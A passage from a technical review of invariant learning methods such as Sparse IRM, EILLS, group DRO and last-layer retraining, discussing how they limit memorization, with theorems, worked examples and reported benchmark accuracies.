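The projection subtracts the same amount from every probability and limits the results to between 0 and 1. With a budget of 2, the probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.83, 0.73, 0.43 and 0. The weights therefore compete for the budget during training, whereas MRM selects them only after dense training. At the end, the algorithm draws one mask and keeps the weights that the mask turns on.

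### The linear theorem

The theory returns to the linear model with invariant, spurious and random features, where the mask selects features. Zhou and colleagues set $K$ equal to the number of invariant features. Their Theorem 1 states that if each of the two environments has more than

$$Q_1 + Q_2 \ln(d/\delta)$$

examples, where $d$ is the total number of features, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the correct mask has a lower objective than every other mask within the budget. The constants $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on $K$, the noise and the differences between the environments, among other things.

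A wrong mask within this budget either contains a spurious feature or lacks an invariant one. If it replaces invariant features with random ones, its loss is higher because the random ones don't help predict new labels.

If it contains a spurious feature, the penalty detects the difference between environments. The best weights in environment $e$ solve $\Sigma^e \beta = u$, where $\Sigma^e$ is the covariance matrix of the selected features and $u$ is their covariance with the label. In this model $u$ is the same in both environments, and $\Sigma^1$ and $\Sigma^2$ differ only in the noise variances $a_j^1$ and $a_j^2$ of the spurious features. If one $\beta$ were optimal in both, subtracting the two equations would give

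$$(a_j^1 - a_j^2)\,\beta_j = 0$$

for every spurious feature $j$. A spurious feature whose noise differs between environments can therefore have no weight in a shared optimum.

The logarithm comes from counting masks. There are at most about $d^K$ of them, and the number of examples needed to ensure that none is selected by chance grows with $\ln d^K = K \ln d$. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles this logarithm. The number of examples needed also grows with $\lambda$, because a heavier penalty magnifies chance differences between the samples.

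### A correction and a faster method

Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof by Zhou and colleagues mixes up empirical and population quantities. One step compares the losses, on the same sample, of the weights that are best on that sample and the weights that are best in the full distribution. Zhou and colleagues equate the difference in loss with a squared distance between the two sets of weights, which Du and Banerjee say is generally untrue for an arbitrary set of features.

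For exact least squares, though, this equality holds for any set of features. In the earlier example with the points $(1,\ 1.5)$ and $(2,\ 1.5)$, moving the slope from its best value of 0.9 to 1 raises the loss by 0.025, which is $0.1^2$ times the average squared input of 2.5. The gap seems to lie in the next step, where Zhou and colleagues bound the distance as if label noise were the only source of error. When a mask omits an invariant feature, the part of the label that depends on that feature becomes additional error. Du and Banerjee do identify a missing term of this kind and attribute it to the misspecified model.

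Du and Banerjee's own theorem recovers a similar guarantee for any number of environments. It uses an InvRat-type penalty and again allows at most $d_{\text{inv}}$ features, where $d_{\text{inv}}$ is the number of invariant features. The number of examples per environment must grow polynomially with $d_{\text{inv}}$ but only logarithmically with $d$. This result requires an extra parameter for how strongly each spurious feature follows the label. In the original model, where every spurious feature follows the label at full strength, their bounds also depend on the numbers of spurious and random features, so the purely logarithmic claim does not carry over.

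Both theorems compare all the masks within the budget and do not show that training finds the best one. For a practical method, Du and Banerjee use *iterative hard thresholding* on the final layer. After each gradient step, it keeps the $s$ largest weights and sets the others to zero:

$$v^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_s\big(v^t - \eta \nabla \hat L(v^t)\big).$$

With $s = 2$, the weights $(0.9, -0.7, 0.2, 0.05)$ become $(0.9, -0.7, 0, 0)$. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again after a later gradient step, unlike one removed in a single round of pruning.

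Their Theorem 3 bounds the distance between the learned weights and the best invariant weights by a constant times

$$\lambda_{\max}^2 \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{inv}} \log d}{n}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}}{\kappa_s}.$$

The first part shrinks with more data, but the second does not contain $n$. So the theorem, as stated, guarantees that the weights come within some distance of the right ones, but not that the error goes to zero.

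### Selecting variables in linear regression

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, obtained more complete guarantees for regression on known variables. The sparse form of their method, EILLS, minimizes

$$\hat R(\beta) + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \ne 0} \sum_e \omega_e \Big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}_e\big[(y - \beta^\top x)\,x_j\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\beta\|_0,$$

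where $\hat R$ is the average squared error, the $\omega_e$ are weights that sum to 1, and $\|\beta\|_0$ is the number of variables in use. The middle term is IRMv1's squared gradient, up to a constant, but only for variables that the model uses.

This restriction matters because the error of an invariant predictor is often correlated with variables it ignores. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a cause $x_1$ produces the label $y$, and the label produces an effect $x_2 = s\,y + \text{noise}$, so $x_2$ also contains the noise in $y$. If $s$ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, a penalty on both variables is 0.156 for the invariant weights $(1, 0)$ but only 0.004 for the mixture $(0.78, 0.28)$. With the restriction, the invariant weights have no penalty.

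Sparse IRM's masks do the same in the linear model, because features that the mask removes no longer enter the gradient. But Du and Banerjee's formula for hard thresholding includes the gradient for every feature, so their penalty need not be zero at the right answer.

The EILLS penalty still vanishes at a perfect fit, so the last term has to prevent memorization. Suppose there are two environments with 200 examples each, three causes with variance 1, label noise with variance 1, and thousands of other variables. Fitting all 400 labels takes about 400 variables, which gives an objective of $400\lambda$. The true weights give $1 + 3\lambda$, plus a penalty of about 0.3 from chance correlations when $\gamma$ is 20. The perfect fit has the higher objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0033.

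Fan and colleagues prove that this method selects exactly the right variables with high probability, even when there are more variables than examples. The number of examples must be large compared with $s^* \ln p / \beta_{\min}^2$, where $s^*$ is the number of true variables, $p$ is the total number of variables, and $\beta_{\min}$ is the smallest true weight. Two environments can be enough. The user does not need to know $s^*$, but must choose $\lambda$ from a range that depends on $\beta_{\min}$.

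The main condition is that any set of variables containing a spurious one has different best weights in at least two environments. This can fail by coincidence. For example, if $s$ is 2 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the best slope for predicting $y$ from $x_2$ alone is 0.4 in both, so the relationship looks invariant.

In simulations with 12 variables, EILLS approached the true weights as the sample grew. IRM stayed close to ordinary least squares, even though Fan and colleagues used the true weights to choose its penalty strength. Memorization cannot explain IRM's result, because the model had only 12 weights.

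### The cost of searching

EILLS searches all subsets of variables to guarantee the best solution. The number of subsets grows from 4,096 for 12 variables to about $10^{21}$ for 70. For 70 variables, Fan and colleagues used a Gumbel approximation from *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which is the same kind of relaxation as in Sparse IRM. It works in their simulations but isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

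*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a linear model with two environments has any nontrivial invariant set is NP-hard. The proof translates a logical formula into covariance matrices so that each way of making the formula true corresponds to one invariant set. An algorithm could solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of variables only if P = NP, which is probably false.

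The problem is hard even when the exact covariances are given, so more data would not help. It also remains hard when the environments differ enough to determine the right answer. In ordinary sparse regression, penalizing the sum of absolute weights (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of variables gives an efficient method with good predictions. Gu and colleagues show that no efficient method can guarantee reasonable predictions for the invariance problem in general, again unless P = NP.

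These are worst-case statements. Du and Banerjee's method avoids the barrier by assuming a particular data model. Gu and colleagues also propose an L1 penalty that is larger for variables whose inclusion makes predictions vary across environments. Under additional conditions, it finds the invariant solution with a manageable amount of computation. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling* (2025) also aim to avoid the exhaustive search. The latter approximates its posterior over feature sets when there are many features.

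### Scores and the color probe

Sparse IRM's experimental results are strong. Zhou and colleagues report these test accuracies in percent. The IRMv1, MRM and Sparse IRM columns all use the IRMv1 penalty. The MNIST networks have width 640, and the last two rows use ResNet-18.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | MRM | Sparse IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 50,000 images | 22.57 | 60.21 | 69.32 | 73.61 | 74.52 |
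| Colored MNIST, 20,000 | 24.83 | 36.80 | 53.58 | 68.54 | 71.62 |
| Full Colored MNIST, 50,000 | 28.10 | 57.51 | 55.91 | 69.47 | 75.72 |
| Full Colored MNIST, 20,000 | 31.45 | 41.18 | 43.42 | 63.26 | 71.27 |
| ColoredObject | 51.6 | 72.5 | 58.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| CifarMnist | 39.5 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 83.7 |

Sparse IRM beats IRMv1 by the most on Colored MNIST with 20,000 images, where memorization is easiest. It also improves as the network widens, from 63.49% at 64 units to 73.61% at 640 with 50,000 images, whereas IRMv1 declines beyond 160 units. On CifarMnist, Sparse IRM still falls almost 20 points short of the oracle.

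The color probe, the small network that predicted color from IRMv1's representation with 89% accuracy, gives more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained it on images whose color was unrelated to the label, so it could not infer color from the class. With MRM's representation, it predicted color correctly on 83% of test images. With Sparse IRM's, it did no better than guessing on either the test images (50%) or its own training images. Sparse IRM had removed the color information, at least as far as a two-layer network could detect.

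All these datasets have artificial shortcuts. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used real data, combining IRM with sparse feature masks to predict where landmines remain in Colombia. Its model outperformed ERM-based ones, but the masks were meant to make the model easier to interpret, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorization.

### Why half the weights might be enough

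The training accuracies support the claim that Sparse IRM limits memorization. On Full Colored MNIST with 50,000 images and a network width of 640, Sparse IRM fitted 79.2% of the training labels, close to the oracle's 79.7% and far below IRMv1's 89.8%.

The number of weights kept does not explain this. The algorithm that Zhou and colleagues list keeps half the weights, which leaves nearly 6 million in ResNet-18. The width-640 network on Colored MNIST keeps about 330,000, far more than its 50,000 training images. A full network of width 390 has slightly fewer weights, about 305,000, but with IRMv1 it scored 10 points below Sparse IRM when trained on 50,000 images and 21 points below when trained on 20,000.

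The linear theorem does not explain it either, because sparse weights are not the same as sparse features. Removing a weight in the theorem removes a feature, but a network's hidden unit that loses half of its 640 inputs still has 320, and a few of these can be enough to carry color. Du and Banerjee note that Sparse IRM's representation need not be sparse and that its final layer remains dense.

Their own method does select features in the final layer, but this has a different weakness. A network can memorize the training data in its earlier layers and output its final answer as a single feature, which satisfies even a limit of one feature. Limiting the final layer therefore prevents memorization only if the earlier layers have not already memorized the data. Du and Banerjee's theory takes the features as given, an assumption that is more realistic for a fixed pretrained network than for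 one that learns its features from the same labels.

Another possible explanation is the noise from the random masks. When training starts, the first projection lowers each probability from 1 to about one half, so every weight's effect varies from step to step. This variation may make it hard for a network to store individual labels through precise combinations of weights. The effect would resemble that of the random classifiers in the simplified version of Bayesian IRM. One could test this by training once with a fixed mask that keeps half the weights and once with random masks but no lasting budget.

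Du and Banerjee reran Sparse IRM alongside hard thresholding, with these results in percent:

| Method | ResNet-18 on CifarMnist, test | Full Colored MNIST, training | Full Colored MNIST, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.93 | 90.00 | 28.32 |
| IRMv1 | 52.86 | 70.77 | 58.88 |
| Sparse IRM | 57.30 | 92.20 | 65.16 |
| IRMv1 with hard thresholding | 62.44 | 80.83 | 63.03 |
| Oracle | 77.85 | 73.06 | 71.36 |

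The Full Colored MNIST results are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. Sparse IRM fitted more of the training labels than even ERM, yet its test accuracy was second only to the oracle's. With the noise and color rates that Zhou and colleagues used, a network could fit only about 85% of the labels without memorizing any. If Du and Banerjee used the same rates, their Sparse IRM network had memorized much of the rest. It still had higher test accuracy than an IRMv1 network that showed no sign of memorization, so its advantage cannot have come from memorizing less. It may have learned the digits better and kept the labels it memorized from affecting its predictions on other images.

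The CifarMnist runs had an even looser budget, keeping 88% of the weights. If this density applies to ResNet-18's 512 final features, hard thresholding kept about 450 of them. It also cut the sum of the final layer's absolute weights from 18.65 to 9.10. Removing the smallest 12% of the weights can lower this sum by at most 12%, so the remaining weights must have become smaller too. Smaller weights may limit the network's confidence, which would help keep the penalty from vanishing. Hard thresholding uses no random masks, so mask noise cannot explain its gain. It added 4% to ERM's training time, compared with 23% for Sparse IRM.

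The user must choose the budget because the number of invariant features is usually unknown. Zhou and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to $K$, and Du and Banerjee found that small changes in $s$ made little difference. This makes the budget easier to choose, but it also suggests that the methods do not work as in the theorems, where the budget equals or closely tracks the number of invariant features. Du and Banerjee chose $s$ by a grid search for each dataset. A user who did this with validation data from the training environments could choose a network that relies on color.

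### Comparison with Bayesian IRM

On ColoredObject, Zhou and colleagues report 87.4% for Sparse IRM and 78.1% for Bayesian IRM, but the two scores may come from different versions of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues list 5% label noise, while Lin and colleagues list 10% in the Bayesian IRM paper. Both papers give exactly 78.1% for Bayesian IRM, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues copied the score instead of rerunning the method. The oracle scores differ, at 87.9% in the Sparse IRM paper and 85.3% in the Bayesian IRM paper, as one would expect if the newer version had less noise. One of the listed noise levels could also be a misprint.

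Comparing each method with its own paper's oracle reduces the problem. Sparse IRM is 0.5 points below its oracle and Bayesian IRM is 7.2 points below, so Sparse IRM probably has an advantage on this dataset, though a smaller one than the 9.3 points in the table of results. The comparison on CifarMnist is fairer because both papers list 10% noise and give the oracle 83.7%. Sparse IRM leads there by 63.9% to 59.3%.

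On Colored MNIST, the two methods are closer. At width 390 with 50,000 images, Sparse IRM scored 72.48%, 0.5 points below its oracle, and Bayesian IRM scored 69.97%, 2.5 points below its own. With 20,000 images, Sparse IRM scored 67.92% and Bayesian IRM scored 67.02%, which were 2.1 and 2.4 points below their respective oracles. Zhou and colleagues did not test Sparse IRM with 5,000 or 10,000 images, where Bayesian IRM had its largest lead over IRMv1.

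## Limiting memorization and enforcing invariance on held-out data

An invariance penalty vanishes when the network has fitted the examples used to compute it. To prevent this, one can keep the network from fitting those examples or compute the penalty on others. The first approach tends to reduce accuracy, and the second requires data the network has not yet seen.

### Weight decay and early stopping

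Weight decay adds a multiple of the weights' squared norm to the loss. A very low cross-entropy requires large weights, so strong weight decay keeps the training losses above zero. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the data.

Lin and colleagues tried both with IRMv1 on 10,000 Colored MNIST images. Their default weight decay was 0.001. The accuracies are in percent:

| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training | Test |
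|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.21 | 21.84 |
| 0.001 | No | 86.39 | 35.60 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.20 | 41.92 |
| 0.01 | No | 65.29 | 49.78 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.61 | 50.69 |
| 0.1 | No | 50.47 | 50.44 |

With two classes, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network with a weight decay of 0.1 learned almost nothing, so it did not memorize the training data. It scores higher than the networks in the first three rows only because they rely on color, which usually indicates the wrong class at test time.

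The networks with a weight decay of 0.01 fitted about 65% of their training labels, so they did learn something. We would expect a test accuracy near 50% from a network that follows the digit on some images and the color on others. Reducing memorization was therefore not enough to make the network invariant. Bayesian IRM scored 66.40% on the same amount of data.

Neither technique needs extra data, but weight decay shrinks the weights that detect digits along with those that memorize labels. The values in the table are a factor of ten apart, so an intermediate value might do somewhat better. It would be hard to find, because accuracy on new images from the training environments favors networks that rely on color.

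### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, had far more success with the same two techniques. They divided each dataset into groups, one for every combination of label and spurious feature, such as water birds on land. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss $\hat R_g$ of the worst group:

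$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat R_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it exponentially with the group's loss, so the groups with the highest losses dominate the updates. It has no invariance penalty, but it fails in the same way when the network fits the training data perfectly. If every group's loss is zero, the largest is zero too, and any solution of ERM also solves group DRO.

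Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also trained BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often accompany a contradiction. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
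| Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. They tied on CelebA and almost tied on MultiNLI, but group DRO led by almost 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report these results but write that group DRO brought no improvement in this regime. As with IRMv1, the group DRO objective can still affect training before the network fits the training data perfectly.

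Strong weight decay meant a value of 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001. Early stopping meant training for one pass over the images, or three passes for BERT. None of the seven weight decay strengths tested helped BERT.

Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy. A model that cannot fit every example misclassifies some, and under ERM these errors concentrate in the small groups because they contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the worst group's loss, so the choice of objective matters again once regularization keeps the training losses above zero.

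The contrast with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST may have several causes. ResNet-50 and BERT had already learned useful features from other data, so strong regularization did not necessarily prevent them from recognizing birds or faces. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST were deliberately corrupted, unlike those in the group DRO experiments. Group DRO also uses more information than IRMv1 because it needs the spurious feature of every training example, not just the environment.

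That labeling is the main drawback, but approximate labels can be enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups. The drop in average accuracy was small. On Waterbirds, it fell from 97.4% to 96.6% with strong weight decay and to 93.2% with early stopping.

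Small groups remain easier to memorize than large ones. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. At $C = 2$, the value that did best on validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 water birds on land, and 0.03 to that of the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

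### One classifier per environment, then two weights

The impossibility theorem in *Malign Overfitting* comes with an algorithm that succeeds where interpolating methods fail. It imposes invariance only in a second stage, on fresh data and with two free parameters:

1. Split each environment's data into two halves.
2. For each environment $e$, average $y_i x_i$ over the first half. This gives a classifier $w_e$.
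3. On the second half, look for weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the combined classifier $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. The larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ must be 1, and the average output on examples with label 1 must be the same in both environments.
4. Among the weights that satisfy this constraint, keep those with the higher total score $\sum_i y_i f(x_i)$ on the second half, where $f$ is the combined classifier's output.

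The constraint in step 3 is a version of the fairness criterion *equal opportunity*. For loans, it would require qualified applicants from two populations to receive the same average score.

Suppose the spurious coefficients are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$. Apart from noise, the first-stage classifiers are $w_1 = \mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2 = \mu_c + 0.5\,\mu_s$, so the combined classifier is

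$$(v_1 + v_2)\,\mu_c + (v_1 + 0.5\,v_2)\,\mu_s.$$

Its average outputs on examples with label 1 are

$$(v_1+v_2)\,r_c^2 + (v_1 + 0.5\,v_2)\,r_s^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (v_1+v_2)\,r_c^2 + 0.5\,(v_1 + 0.5\,v_2)\,r_s^2$$

in the first and second environments. These are equal only if $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2 = 0$, which forces the weights into the ratio $1 : -2$. The candidates are $(0.5, -1)$, which gives $-0.5\,\mu_c$ and predicts the wrong class, and $(-0.5, 1)$, which gives $0.5\,\mu_c$. The second has the higher score. Subtracting half of $w_1$ from $w_2$ has removed the spurious direction and left the core one.

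This classifier does not fit its training data. The first environment's examples enter it with a negative weight, and in the theorem's setting each example's noise is much stronger than the signal, so the classifier gets nearly all the first-stage examples from that environment wrong. It is still accurate on new examples because it does not contain their noise.

Subtraction also weakens the signal relative to the noise. If both environments have the same number of examples, the core signal is about three times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a plain average of $w_1$ and $w_2$. With coefficients of 1 and 0.9, the weights would be $(-0.9, 1)$ and the signal 19 times weaker, which would take about 360 times as many examples to offset. Even a method that avoids memorization therefore needs many more examples when the environments are similar.

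### The guarantee and the Waterbirds test

Wald and colleagues prove that the algorithm works on finite samples, whereas most earlier guarantees for invariant learning assume unlimited data. Their Proposition 2 requires the two spurious coefficients to differ by more than 0.1. For any target error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the robust error is then at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that there are enough examples and both signals are strong enough. One of the conditions on the core signal is

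$$r_c^2 \;\ge\; C_c\,\sigma^2 \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{68}{\delta}}\; Q^{-1}(\epsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_{\min}}},$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller environment. Four times as many examples thus halve the squared signal that this condition demands. The constant $C_c$ has no stated value, so the result shows how the requirement scales but does not give a usable sample size. The spurious signal must be strong enough too. If it is weak, noise in the held-out sample can hide the difference between environments that the constraint uses.

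The proof bounds the spurious part of the classifier relative to the core part, which is roughly

$$\frac{v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2}{v_1 + v_2}\cdot\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}.$$

The constraint drives the first numerator toward zero as the samples grow. The first denominator remains at least half the difference between the coefficients, so the whole expression shrinks.

Wald and colleagues tested the two-stage method in simulations, using a REx penalty in the second stage instead of the exact constraint. Unlike the other invariance methods, the two-stage method remained robust as the dimension grew.

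In their Waterbirds test, the penalty stopped working on an ordinary classifier at about 1,000 features. For the two-stage version, they trained one classifier per background and then fitted two weights with the same penalty. Here the penalty narrowed the gap between the two backgrounds' false negative rates (the shares of positive examples that the classifier misses) by an average of 20%, whatever the number of features. A gap of 10 points, for example, would shrink to 8.

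In this test, Wald and colleagues trained both stages on the whole training set instead of holding out data, because the penalty already depended on few examples and splitting would have left even fewer. The result therefore supports limiting the second stage to two weights, which cannot be adjusted to individual images, but it does not show how much a separate sample would add. With many features, each first-stage classifier may have memorized the images from its own background, in which case the penalty partly measures those memorized answers.

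The algorithm as written uses only half the data in the first stage. The proof also allows uneven splits, and Wald and colleagues expect that giving the first stage more data would work better.

### Retraining the last layer

Training a deep network can be divided in a similar way, into learning features and learning how to use them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) first trains the whole network by ERM, then discards its last layer and fits a new one on held-out data in which all groups have the same size. Balancing the groups breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label, so the method needs no invariance penalty.

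The new layer is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues fit it on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Their accuracies, in percent, include CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims:

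| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Retrained, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining one layer roughly matches group DRO but lowers average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Retraining works because ERM learns the invariant features even when it relies on the spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

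The last layer should be retrained on data that is new to the network, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data works worse. Memorization could explain this. The network's features may already encode the labels of images it has memorized, so the new layer can fit those labels without relying on the invariant features.

Balanced data can be scarce. If 5,000 Colored MNIST images are held out, half from each training environment, color disagrees with the label on about 750 of them, so a balanced subset contains only about 1,500. Selecting that subset also requires knowing each image's color. On Waterbirds, the comparison with ERM somewhat favors retraining, because the validation set contains more water birds on land than the 56 in the training set. CelebA's validation set is not artificially balanced in this way, and retraining helped even more there.

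Retraining the last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined a simple digit to a photograph of a car or truck and labeled each image by the photograph. They could recover the photograph's class well from the network's features when the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training examples, but not when it always agreed. Retraining the last layer also reduces reliance on texture less than training the whole network does. On ImageNet images without their original texture, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network raised it to 81.4%.

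According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set. They held back random training examples and retrained the last layer with more weight on the high-loss ones, which the network gets wrong or barely gets right. An invariance penalty on the last layer would be another option when only the environments are known. Grunenwald and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in their text experiments, where they applied IRMv1 to a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder.

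### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis's modified penalties simulate more extreme environments, an idea they took from REx. A loss is an average over a distribution, so $2R^1 - R^2$ can represent the loss in an imagined environment. If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, it agrees 70% of the time in the imagined one.

IRMv1's penalty does not combine in this way, because it squares an average. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's gradient first and then average:

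$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x), y)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $m$ environments, their first penalty is the largest extrapolated combination,

$$(1 - m\alpha)\max_e J_e + \alpha \sum_e J_e,$$

where a negative $\alpha$ sets how far to extrapolate. For two environments and $\alpha = -1$, this is twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller. Their second penalty adds $\gamma$ times the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum.

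On Colored MNIST with unlimited data, $J_e$ is about 0.23 in both environments for the digit reader, and 0.49 and 0.28 for the color reader. The first penalty at $\alpha = -1$ is then 0.23 for the digit reader and 0.70 for the color reader, so the gap is wider than without extrapolation. In the second penalty, the color reader's variance is only 0.011, compared with a sum of 0.77. Since $\gamma$ was at most 1 in the image experiments, extrapolation adds very little to the second penalty.

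Neither version solves the memorization problem, because $J_e$ still vanishes when a network fits every example with high confidence. The digit reader's $J_e$ stays at 0.23 regardless of how much data there is, because the flipped labels always produce large gradients, whereas IRMv1's penalty on this classifier would be zero with unlimited data. The new penalties therefore favor a memorizer over an invariant predictor even more than IRMv1 does. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that a low training loss forces IRMv1's penalty to be small, which is an argument against IRMv1 but does not show that its replacements avoid the problem.

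Their comparison of two network sizes on Colored MNIST also covered the new penalties. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Penalty | Three layers, 0.3 million parameters | ResNet-18, 11.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Largest combination | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Sum plus variance | 65.9 | 68.1 |

The second penalty's lead over IRMv1 grows from 0.2 points in the smaller network to 3.4 in the larger one. This might mean the penalty limits memorization, but the networks differ in architecture as well as size, and the comparison doesn't include smaller training sets or training losses.

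The benefit was clearest in the linear model with ten weights, which could not memorize its 2,000 examples. For moderately similar environments, the first penalty reduced the error in the weights on the causes from 0.80 to 0.22. For the most similar pair, the error was still 1.01, about the same as from ignoring the causes. There is therefore better evidence that extrapolation helps with similar environments than with memorization. It needs no extra data, but it adds a setting to tune.

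### Overfitting the held-out data

A researcher who repeatedly retrains a model and checks it on the same held-out data can overfit that data, even though the model's two weights cannot memorize thousands of labels. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true gap of 10 points in false negative rates, with rates of 15% and 25% on the two backgrounds. With 100 held-out positive examples per background, the measured gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the model with the smallest measured gap would typically appear to have no gap. With 1,000 examples per background, it would show a gap of about 7 points. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

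The studies above offer only indirect evidence on this question. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their Waterbirds validation set and warn that tuning on an unbalanced set could be harder and noisier. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for spurious correlations use group-labeled data for tuning, even those that do not train on it. Their method has only one setting to tune, the strength of the L1 penalty, which gives less opportunity to overfit than a search over whole training runs.

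Yoshida and Slavakis searched ten values of $\alpha$ and ten of $\gamma$, and on the colored datasets they selected models using validation data from the test environment. If ten settings were equally good and their scores varied independently by half a point, the best would score about 0.8 points above the average by chance. The gains on ResNet-18 were larger, at 2.1 and 3.4 points, so selection alone probably does not explain them.

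A third sample, kept aside until all tuning is finished, gives an unbiased check but leaves less data for training and tuning. If this sample comes from the training environments, it cannot reveal a spurious feature whose relation to the label happens to be the same in all of them.
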